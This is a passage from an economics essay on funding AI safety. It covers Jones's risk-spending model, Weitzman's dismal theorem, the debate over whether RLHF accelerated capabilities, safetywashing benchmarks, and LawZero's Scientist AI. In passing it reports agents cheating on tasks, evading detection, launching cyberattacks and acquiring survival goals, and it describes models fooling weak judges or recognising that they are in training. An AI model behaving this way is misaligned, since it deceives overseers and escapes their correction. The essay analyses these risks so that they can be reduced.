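In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 percent. Even under this pessimistic assumption, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. If only a fifth of the risk were removable, the best policy would be to spend 5.9 percent of GDP a year.

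### The simulations and their zeros

Because nobody knows the true values, Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing each one at random from its range. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and exactly zero in 33.1 percent. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8 percent.

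In the model, the best amount to spend is zero when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, because each later dollar removes less risk than the one before. This can happen if the risk is small, if spending can remove only a small share of it, or if spending hardly reduces even that share. In Jones's baseline, the best amount falls to zero if spending is one-fifth as effective. It also falls to zero if the risk is cut to 0.1 percent, although avoiding that risk would still be worth $10,000 to each person.

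Jones made every value in each range equally likely, and different ranges would have given a different share of zeros. The zeros in a third of the runs therefore don't imply a one-in-three chance that spending would be wasted.

The results also don't fit the value of life they start from. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs a total of about $134,000 per person. In the baseline, it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even removing the whole 1 percent risk would be worth only $100,000.

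The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The formula measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, so it compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one. If both are measured in years, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Roughly four in five simulated cases would also come out at zero. The paper's results also appear in Jones's slides from August 2025 and in a January 2026 interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where he put the minimum at 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

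The correction weakens the claim that heavy spending is right under almost any assumptions, but a higher risk would restore much of it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. With the other baseline values unchanged, the corrected formula gives spending of about 8 percent of GDP a year for ten years at a 5 percent risk, and no spending at any risk below about 2.4 percent. The case for spending therefore depends much more on the size of the risk, and on how much spending can reduce it, than the published figures suggest.

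### When the expected loss has no limit

Jones treats extinction as a single event with a known probability and a fixed loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) considers what happens without those assumptions and calls the result the dismal theorem.

The theorem combines two ideas. One is the fat tail, where the chance of an outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets more extreme. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares two forecasts of global warming that both give about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 20°C is 0.0045 percent in the thin-tailed forecast and 1.7 percent in the fat-tailed one. Weitzman argues that fat tails are hard to avoid, because extreme events are too rare for us to learn their odds. Even if warming followed an ordinary bell curve, scientists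 would have to estimate its width from limited data, and allowing for the chance that the curve is wider than estimated makes the tail fatter.

The other idea is that a dollar matters more to people who have less. Under a common assumption about risk aversion, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. Suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance that a disaster halves consumption, a 1-in-20 chance that it cuts consumption to a quarter, a 1-in-40 chance that it cuts consumption to an eighth, and so on without end. Multiplying each chance by the value of an extra dollar gives 0.4, then 0.8, then 1.6. Each term is double the last, so the total has no limit, and society should apparently give up nearly all its income to reduce the danger slightly.

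Weitzman didn't recommend that. He capped the loss using a number like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. But the answer then depends on the cap. For a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe, he calculated that people should give up 83 percent of their consumption if the cap is 1,000 times a year's consumption per person. With a cap of 100 times, which is closer to ordinary estimates for one life, the same formula gives 33 percent. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes of this kind, though in 2009 he thought climate change was the most worrying.

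Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that it implies society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely the collision was. He also looked at falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that very deep falls were too rare to produce an unlimited expected loss, unless people are more averse to risk than economists usually observe. His data are useful evidence about wars and depressions, but we can't learn much about the odds of extinction from countries that survived.

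Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, show that the best amount to spend can be finite even where the theorem holds, because the theorem concerns the value of the first dollar passed on to the future and each additional dollar is worth less. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that this line of argument assumes people can pass resources on with certainty. If spending only changes the odds of a catastrophe, as spending on AI risk does, the unlimited result can come back.

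Pindyck's own objection is that an extra dollar may be worth a great deal to somebody close to starvation, but not an infinite amount, and that once its value has an upper limit, the expected loss is finite. Millner accepts this and concludes that the real disagreement is about how a society should value a catastrophe, which can't be settled with statistics.

Jones avoids the problem by capping the possible loss at the death of everyone alive. He values each life at $10 million, so a 1 percent risk of losing them all gives a finite expected loss. But the cap is low because he leaves out everyone not yet born. When he adds future people equal in number to the present population, his baseline answer rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Leigh mentions estimates that trillions of people could still live, and giving full weight to all of them would bring back Weitzman's difficulty.

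### From a value to a price

Jones calculates that removing a 1 percent risk of death for 340 million Americans would be worth $34 trillion. Setting a Pigouvian tax requires a different number, the harm done by one more unit of the activity, which cannot be derived from this total. Similarly, a town can decide that a flood wall is worth $20 million without knowing how much each paved driveway adds to the flood.

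Dividing the $34 trillion by the number of AI chips would give an average that could be wrong for every chip, since some uses are far more dangerous than others. The harm from one developer's release also depends on what other developers do, whereas the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide hardly depends on what other emitters do. If a rival would release a similar system a month later, the first release may add little to the total risk, even when that total is high. Jones describes the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each expects the danger to arrive whether or not it slows down.

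Even without a price on the risk, a government could act on the value of reducing it by paying for protection directly. It might raise the money with a tax on chips, but it would set the rate to meet its budget rather than to reflect the harm each chip does.

The calculation leaves open who should pay. The representative person in the model decides for everyone and receives all the benefit, but no real person or company is in that position. Suppose 100 million people each gave $5,000 and together lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Each would gain $10,000 worth of safety. But anyone who kept the $5,000 would lose only about a hundredth of a cent's worth of safety, because the other contributions would still achieve nearly all of the reduction in risk. People not yet born would benefit too, but as Leigh points out, they can't vote, sue or buy insurance against extinction.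 Politicians also have a reason to hold back, because voters rarely notice a disaster that didn't happen.

The model also can't show which kind of protection to choose, because it treats all protection as a single quantity, *x*, which could stand for safety research, governance work or delay. The pandemic comparison fits delay best, because most of the 4 percent of GDP was output that people gave up rather than money spent on medicine. In his August 2025 slides, Jones lists slowing down, funding safety research and concentrating on narrow systems, such as those for medical research, as possible strategies, but he doesn't choose among them.

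The largest gap in the calculation is how much any of this would reduce the risk. The slides describe $100 billion a year as easy to justify. Over ten years, that would cost each American about $2,900. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending would have to lower everyone's chance of death by about 0.03 percentage points to be worth it. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, it would lower that chance by only about 0.01 percentage points. Those assumptions are placeholders, since he has no measurements of how much risk a given amount of money removes, and his simulations allow for almost anything from no effect to nearly complete success.

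In the model, another dollar of spending may fail to reduce the risk, but it can never increase it. That might be true of spending on a cleaner process for a power station, but research that makes an AI system easier to control can also make it easier to sell, which could increase the risk.

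## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: safety research that improved products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Researchers who worried about losing control of advanced AI did much of the early work on it. By 2022 OpenAI had used it to train ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass audience. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether the research lowered the risk from AI or raised it by drawing more money into building stronger systems.

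### Learning a goal from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each and adjusts itself to earn more. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but for most of what people want, nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that cleans a table. A simple formula based on the robot's sensors would often reward behaviour that doesn't leave the table clean. They link this problem to the broader fear that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from human values.

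Their solution was to train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict what people would choose. The system acts in a simulated world, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind of clip people pick, the system trains to earn higher scores, and the cycle repeats. Because the reward model stood in for them, people had to judge less than 1 percent of what the system did.

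If the reward model gives clip A a total score of *r*_A and clip B a total score of *r*_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

*e*^(*r*_A) / (*e*^(*r*_A) + *e*^(*r*_B))

Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible. Chess ratings convert a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way.

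A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. The judges only had to recognise a good backflip, not perform one or describe it mathematically. Relying on their judgement also limits the method, because the system learns to produce whatever they approve of. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting fresh comparisons during training stopped the system from exploiting errors in the reward model, but these comparisons can't correct errors that the judges fail to notice.

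### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its language model of 2020, to predict the next word on web pages. This taught it a great deal, but predicting a web page is a different task from answering a question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to close the gap, with the help of about 40 contractors. The work had three steps:

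1. Contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings.
3. The model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and the researchers adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

They called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred answers from a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time. The final stage of training this larger version took less than 2 percent of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

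Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment (making models do what people intend) was more cost-effective than training larger models. They also found that RLHF had a low "alignment tax", their term for how much worse a model gets at other tasks when it is aligned. They saw this as an advantage for safety, because developers may not align their models if doing so makes them worse.

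The direct effects on safety were smaller and less consistent. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it did no better on tests for bias. When prompted to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions. So RLHF reduced some accidents but made some kinds of deliberate misuse easier.

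When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had trained the model the same way as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT team, later said that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than models programmers had been able to use for almost a year. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

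RLHF was only one reason for ChatGPT's success. ChatGPT was also free and had a simple chat window, which earlier models lacked. OpenAI had already released two similar models, one trained with RLHF and one trained only on good examples, and people who compared them found a modest difference. As evidence that RLHF mattered, critics of RLHF research cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned hostile to users in early 2023 and which they believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had probably trained it badly.

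### Whether the work raised or lowered the risk

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, has defended the research by arguing that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became profitable, so the early work only made this happen sooner. It also let safety researchers find out where the basic method fails and start on something better. Many of the more ambitious proposals also depend on learning from expensive human judgements. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges the result. Such ideas would have been hard to test before the simple version worked.

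Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, from 2017 to 2020, made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. He doubts that holding back useful techniques would gain much time, because people would underestimate what AI could do for a while, then catch up quickly when they found out. He expects most of the valuable safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study the failures directly.

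The critics think the acceleration was much larger. *Is AI alignment on track?*, an essay on guzey.com, argues that without RLHF there would have been no ChatGPT and no Claude, and that the people who developed RLHF were alignment researchers worried about extinction. *What just happened?* traces how "alignment research" at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic came to include work that boosted capabilities.

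*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) extends the objection to alignment work in general. It describes alignment as safety that the market supplies, and says this work speeds up the commercial and military development of powerful models. Nielsen sees the power of the technology as the main danger, because faster scientific discovery could make it easier to create engineered pathogens or new weapons. A system that always obeyed its user would still pose that danger. If Nielsen is right, even completely successful alignment would remove only part of the risk, and faster development would increase the rest.

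Christiano and one of his critics each estimated how much ChatGPT had sped up AI development. The critic estimated that it had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, and credited RLHF with at least half of the increase. Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure because the total was so large. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because ChatGPT's success had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

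Even periods this short could matter. Suppose every extra year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing three days would then raise it by about 0.008 points, and losing eight weeks, half of the critic's upper figure, would raise it by about 0.15 points. To avoid raising the overall risk, RLHF must have lowered it by at least as much in other ways. Nobody has measured how much the lost time raised the risk or how much RLHF otherwise lowered it.

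The argument that RLHF would have come anyway also reduces the credit its developers can claim. If companies would have adopted it two years later, the early work brought only two years of its safety benefits and two years of its harms. Christiano's defence therefore depends heavily on what safety researchers did with the head start. He argues more convincingly that the harm was small than that the benefit was large, since he concedes that the head start was worth less than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about 100 times larger.

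### The net value of a safety project

The dispute is easier to follow with the costs and benefits written out. Before subtracting what the research costs,

net value = *R* + *B* − *H*

where *R* is the value of the risk the project removes, *B* is the ordinary benefit of any gain in capability, such as better products, and *H* is the harm from capabilities advancing faster. Each term counts only the difference the project makes. If someone else would have made the same discovery a month later, all three are small. Jones's calculation of how much to spend on reducing the risk contains only *R*, and so does the usual argument for subsidising safety research.

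Two hypothetical projects each cost $20 million. One trains a model to follow instructions more reliably, and the other develops a way to detect models that behave well only during tests. Each removes $40 million of expected harm, and the developer would keep half of each project's ordinary benefit as profit.

| Millions of dollars | Following instructions | Detecting false good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
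| Risk removed (*R*) | 40 | 40 |
| Ordinary benefit (*B*) | 100 | 2 |
| Harm from faster capabilities (*H*) | 90 | 1 |
| Net value before costs | 50 | 41 |
| Net value after costs | 30 | 21 |
| Developer's revenue from the project | 50 | 1 |

The work on following instructions is worth more to society, but it needs no subsidy, because the developer would spend $20 million on it to earn $50 million. If the government paid instead, the developer would save $20 million and the world would get the same research. Without a subsidy, nobody would pay for the detection work, because it would also cost $20 million but earn the developer only $1 million. A subsidy of slightly more than $19 million would make it happen and produce a net gain of $21 million.

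The work on following instructions is also the riskier bet, because its value is the difference between large numbers that nobody knows well. If *H* were $150 million instead of $90 million, the project would leave society $30 million worse off after costs. The developer would go ahead anyway, since the harm falls on other people. The detection work would still be worthwhile if *H* were 20 times higher than in the table. These figures don't account for the possibility that developers might respond to any safety advance by racing faster.

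A Pigouvian tax equal to *H* would solve this problem by making the developer count the harm. Without one, a subsidy for all safety research would pay for some projects that companies would do anyway and might pay for others that do more harm than good.

### Separating safety from capability

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general ability that are a side effect of pursuing a safety goal, and gives RLHF as one example. People prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to write summaries or code that users like partly means making it smarter.

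Capabilities research can help safety too. Training a model on large amounts of general data makes it more accurate and more reliable on unusual inputs. A system that understands the world better may cause fewer accidents. But it can also do more damage if somebody misuses it or if it pursues a harmful goal, so overall risk could rise or fall.

Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to measure a method's effect on general capability as well as on safety, and to aim for methods that improve safety while barely changing capability. They show that this is possible for anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike those in a model's training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection with little effect on accuracy.

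Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study future dangers. They think plenty of neglected problems already exist, and that other people will advance capabilities without safety researchers' help. This is their main disagreement with Christiano, who thinks researchers learn most from building the basic solution and watching it fail. The slow start of research on debate gives Hendrycks and Mazeika some support, because that research had to wait for larger models anyway.

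Both of them later helped test how far existing safety measures are separate from capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title as presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. The researchers used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine 26 chat models' results on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score per model. These scores accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is identical, and −100 percent means it is reversed.

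| What a high score on the test means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understands long passages (used to study supervision of advanced AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people tend to prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Is as confident as its accuracy justifies | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
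| Resists human-written attempts to bypass its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Behaves ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | WMDP biosecurity | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. By that standard, several of the safety benchmarks in effect measured capabilities. Ren and colleagues concluded the same about roughly half of those they examined, including the ones that measure human preferences, which RLHF trains a model to satisfy. A developer could report better "alignment" on such a test just by building a larger model.

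Small changes in a test can greatly change its correlation with capability. In BBQ, a test for social bias, scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −37.3 percent with capability. For the questions in which the text supplies the answer, the correlation was 76.8 percent. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on this second set as evidence of safety.

The correlations don't measure *H*, because they show that more capable models score higher on a test, not that work on the problem makes models more capable. A researcher might find a way to correct misconceptions that has no other effect, even though TruthfulQA scores rise with capability. The results are more useful for predicting which problems will shrink as models improve. Misconceptions probably will, so a subsidy for correcting them would add little. Sycophancy and dangerous knowledge got worse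 as models improved, so the case for subsidizing work on them is stronger.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is any good. The figures also describe models available by 2024, and the correlations can change. Older tests of resistance to misleading text may once have measured something other than capability, but by 2024 one of them, ANLI, had a correlation of 81.5 percent with capability. Ren and colleagues recommend checking the benchmarks again as training methods change.

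Using AI to do research could strengthen the connection in both directions. To train an AI researcher, a developer needs a way to judge its work, and a system might learn to fool a weak judge. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* argues that alignment research will contribute greatly to solving this problem, and so to automating AI research in general. An assistant that helped safety researchers could equally help their colleagues in capabilities research, and companies would have strong commercial reasons to use it there. Interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its answers, might have a similar double use if understanding a model's flaws also helps engineers build a better one. These are predictions rather than measurements, but they suggest that some of the safety work with the largest *R* may also have the largest *H*, so a funder can't assume that a project is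 harmless because its aim is safety.

### What a subsidy should pay for

As with the travel agency's chatbot, companies have good reasons to fund safety work that helps sell their products. Trout gives the example of reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Hallucinations discourage banks and other cautious customers, so a company that eliminated them would gain a large advantage, whereas preventing a rare catastrophe would bring it no such reward.

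In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout cites several signs that developers neglect this second kind of work. News reports describe companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, or running them only after release. OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70 percent said safety research should have a higher priority. When the question mentioned biased decisions as an example of a safety problem, about as many wanted more research, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout infers that the respondents considered catastrophic risks especially neglected. The survey measured only what experts believe, but their answers are consistent with developers' commercial incentives.

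Safety findings also leak to rivals, which is the ordinary spillover problem, and an algorithm is easier to copy than a factory. Most of the cost of safety research comes early, so a company with a small market share has fewer sales over which to recover it. Trout thinks the problem is worst for exploratory research, such as learning how to safely use an AI system that its developers don't trust. RLHF is now far from exploratory, since companies have refined it for years and still rely on it.

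A leak also spreads the safety benefit to more systems, as in the earlier example of four developers who could all use one method, so the standard remedy is a subsidy. But if those developers also learned from the same research how to build more powerful systems, the leak would multiply *H* as well as *R*.

A subsidy therefore does the most good when it pays for work that removes a serious risk, has little commercial use and adds little to capabilities. A tax credit for anything a company called safety research would do less good, because much of the money would go to improving products. A prize for high scores on TruthfulQA or MT-Bench would be worse, since the easiest way to win might be to train a larger model. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers already have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work in grant applications. A funder could ask applicants to report their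 work's effect on capabilities, as Hendrycks and Mazeika propose, and to explain why no company would pay for it.

Research isn't worth funding just because companies have no use for it, since it may not help anyone else either. Companies also stop some of the work they do fund too early. A developer might reduce an error until customers no longer complain, but leave the rare cases that could cause a disaster. Christiano himself says that improving RLHF doesn't automatically count as alignment research. He is most interested in failures too rare to show up in ordinary training, and in questions where people can't easily tell whether an AI's answer is right. His critics could support much of that agenda, even though they disagree with him about what happened after 2017.

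The mutual insurer that Trout proposes could help pay for safety research alongside public grants, as car insurers in the United States already fund a joint institute that tests vehicles and develops safer designs. But an insurer wants to reduce claims on the systems its customers have now. Trout doesn't expect it to pay for entirely new ways of building AI, which some researchers think will be necessary, so governments or donors would have to fund those.

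## Scientist AI and the search for a clean substitute

The most hopeful climate plans need only temporary subsidies for clean energy. Once solar power is cheap enough, people buy it to save money and companies improve it because it sells. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, has proposed a kind of AI that might also need only temporary support. His Scientist AI would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. If customers accepted it in place of AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, the safer technology could eventually pay for itself. Otherwise, governments would have to support it indefinitely or restrict agents.

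### Why substitution matters

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, study how prices and subsidies steer research in an economy that makes one product from a clean input and a dirty one, such as solar and coal power. Total output is

*Y* = (*Y*_c^((ε−1)/ε) + *Y*_d^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

where *Y*_c and *Y*_d are the amounts of the clean and dirty inputs. The number ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can take the place of the other. When the clean input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the dirty one, buyers raise the ratio of clean to dirty by about ε percent. If it becomes 10 percent cheaper, the ratio rises by 5 percent when ε is 0.5 and by 37 percent when ε is 3. When ε is 10, the ratio almost triples.

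The inputs are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The formula gives very different results in the two cases when the economy has plenty of the clean input and little or none of the dirty one:

| Clean input | Dirty input | Output if ε = 3 | Output if ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 107 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If the elasticity of substitution between the clean and dirty inputs is 3, the economy can give up the dirty input and lose little. If it is 0.5, output can never exceed the amount of the dirty input, however much clean input is added, just as extra tyres can't make up for a shortage of engines.

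Scientists in the model work on whichever technology promises higher profits. The more advanced one gives them more to build on and, if the inputs are substitutes, also has the larger market. Coal's head start therefore attracts research that extends it, until the environment passes a point of no return. Suppose the dirty technology is twice as productive and the elasticity of substitution is 3. With the paper's other values, clean research earns about 40 percent as much as dirty research. A subsidy that multiplies its profits by slightly more than 2.5 would move all the scientists to clean research. Once their work has put clean technology far enough ahead, the same two advantages draw research to solar power, and the government can end the subsidy.

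The tax on the dirty input can end too if the inputs are close enough substitutes. Progress in clean technology draws workers out of the dirty sector, but it also makes the economy richer and raises the relative price of the dirty input, which encourages producers to make more of it. The first effect is larger when the elasticity of substitution is above 1/(1 − α), where α is the share of income that goes to machines. If that share is one-third, the threshold is 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, a temporary subsidy still redirects research, but dirty production keeps growing unless the government restrains it permanently. Below 1, output can't keep growing unless the dirty input grows, so the only way to avoid disaster is to stop growth.

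Acemoglu and colleagues also ran simulations based on world energy use. With an elasticity of 10, the best policy moves all research to clean technology at once, and clean inputs make up 90 percent of the total within 30 years. The tax stays low and ends early, but without a research subsidy it would have to start 40 times higher. With an elasticity of 3 and a discount rate of 1.5 percent a year, research doesn't switch for about 50 years and the tax rises for more than 185 years. The temperature climbs for about 300 years and comes close to the 6°C of warming that the paper defines as a disaster.

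### Prediction without goals

In the climate analogy, AI agents correspond to coal. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio suggests that imitating human writing and training by reward both contributed to incidents in 2026 in which agents cheated on tasks, tried to evade detection and launched cyberattacks. A system that imitates human writing picks up human goals, including survival. A system trained by reward behaves as if it were still earning rewards, and staying in operation and gaining control help achieve almost any goal.

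*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI that has understanding but no drive to act on it. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build such a system. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). LawZero wants to increase intelligence while restricting goals and actions.

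*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents a safety case that is the most detailed account of the design. The design's central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separate facts from claims. If a drug company writes that its new pill cures migraines, an ordinary language model learns to produce similar sentences. LawZero would instead record that the company made the claim, which is true whether or not the pill works. "The pill cures migraines" becomes a separate statement of unknown truth, and the Predictor estimates its probability from how well the statement would explain all the evidence.

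These estimates are meant to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability given by weighing the evidence correctly. Suppose 20 percent of such pills work, and companies praise 90 percent of those that work and 60 percent of those that don't. The company's claim then raises the probability from 20 to only 27 percent. Suppose also that independent trials report success for 80 percent of pills that work and 10 percent of those that don't. A reported success then raises the probability from 27 to 75 percent. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements of this kind, which the Predictor scores and users can inspect.

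Training must also not depend on how the Predictor's answers affect the world. If a developer rewarded a forecaster of bank failures whenever a predicted failure happened, the forecaster could get more reward by issuing alarming forecasts that caused bank runs. LawZero would train each Predictor on a fixed set of data and never select it for the effects of its answers. Observations made after its release could go into the training data for a later version, but only as further facts to explain.

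According to a theorem in the safety case, the probability that this training still produces a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. As an illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper doesn't measure *C* or *R*, but it argues that both are small. It argues that *R* is small because a catastrophe would require many false assurances of safety that fit together, which random errors would rarely produce, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern.

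A critic could object that a network might develop a hidden goal-seeking process anyway, and give honest explanations except where its answers affected safety. Bengio and colleagues reply that the process would either show up in the explanations or require a sustained pattern of errors, which training penalises. They concede that a network may hold information it can't express in words. Their argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by missing data, deliberate misuse, or agents people build on top of the Predictor.

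### What LawZero has built

By late 2026 LawZero had published its theory and some experiments but had not demonstrated a working product. The safety case lists what the separation of facts from claims must achieve but gives no finished method for achieving it. LawZero's website also includes a study of existing language models, including Llama and Qwen. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during a particular sentence, and the models could often identify the sentence. One of the disturbances resembles a technique that developers use only in training, so a model might learn to recognise when it is in training. Knowing that would be useful when testing today's models, but it is little evidence of whether Scientist AI will work.

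The project has had enough money to move beyond theory. It began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article promoting the work. The chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026, which LawZero (2026) said would help it train and evaluate core components at scale. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (about US$216 million). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027.

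### Whether it could do an agent's work

Some customers want only an answer. A biologist choosing which of 50 compounds to test against a tumour, for example, needs good estimates and the reasons for them, which a working Scientist AI could supply. Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that its predictions could also guide the design of experiments, so that research wouldn't need agents trained by reward. For work like this, the elasticity of substitution between Scientist AI and such agents could be high.

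A company that wants to fix its software overnight needs a system that can write, test and install the repair. Scientist AI could estimate whether a proposed repair would work, but employees would have to do the rest. The design does allow ordinary software, which LawZero calls scaffolding, to turn the Predictor's estimates into actions. The combined system would be an agent, and the safety theorem covers only the Predictor. So as Scientist AI becomes a better substitute for agents, the argument for its safety covers less of what it does.

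This is a larger obstacle than clean energy faces. Coal and solar power stations deliver the same electricity, and customers don't value the pollution. An agent's freedom to act unsupervised is a source of danger, but it is also much of what customers pay for. Other companies could also build their own agents around a good Predictor, with weaker safeguards or none, whereas a better solar panel doesn't help anyone burn coal. RLHF raised a similar problem, because that safety research also improved the product.

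There seems to be no estimate of the elasticity of substitution between agents and systems like Scientist AI, and it probably varies widely by task. Even a high average might not be enough. In the climate model, a small amount of dirty production is tolerable because the environment recovers if emissions stay low. But if a single agent could cause a catastrophe, replacing 95 percent of agents would still leave thousands that could cause one.

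### Narrow systems and added safeguards

Another possible substitute is a narrow system, built for one kind of task. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins but can't plan a cyberattack. Bengio and colleagues list narrowing a system's knowledge among the ways to reduce the risk from agents, along with limiting its actions and how far ahead it can plan.

A narrow system can completely replace a general one for a single valuable task, but replacing it across many tasks is expensive. Suppose a general model costs $10 billion to train and can do 1,000 kinds of work, while each narrow system costs $50 million. A hospital group that needs only one narrow system saves a great deal, but replacing everything the general model does would cost $50 billion. And a developer that has already trained the general model can offer it for one more task at almost no extra cost.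 Narrow systems therefore seem most promising in fields such as medicine, where the work is valuable enough to justify the cost of a separate system.

Narrowness also doesn't guarantee safety. A system that could only design viruses would be narrow and extremely dangerous. A general agent might also use narrow systems as tools, and better narrow systems would then make the agent more useful and increase demand for it.

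Developers could instead keep the general model and add safety measures, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or using a second system to check its actions. These measures protect people from systems already in use, and customers don't have to give up anything they value. But economically, they resemble a filter on a coal plant's chimney more than a different source of power. Acemoglu and colleagues analyse this case in a separate model, which replaces clean and dirty inputs with one kind of machine that researchers can make either more productive or less polluting. Subsidies for reducing pollution can still prevent a disaster, but they have to be permanent and they slow long-run growth. A better filter makes the existing technology cleaner without creating a rival that could take over its market, so profits alone never keep the research going.

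The safeguards would also have to improve as fast as the use of agents grows. If agents did twice as many tasks each year, the danger per task would have to halve each year to keep the total danger constant. Better safeguards might speed up the growth, since customers would trust agents with more work.

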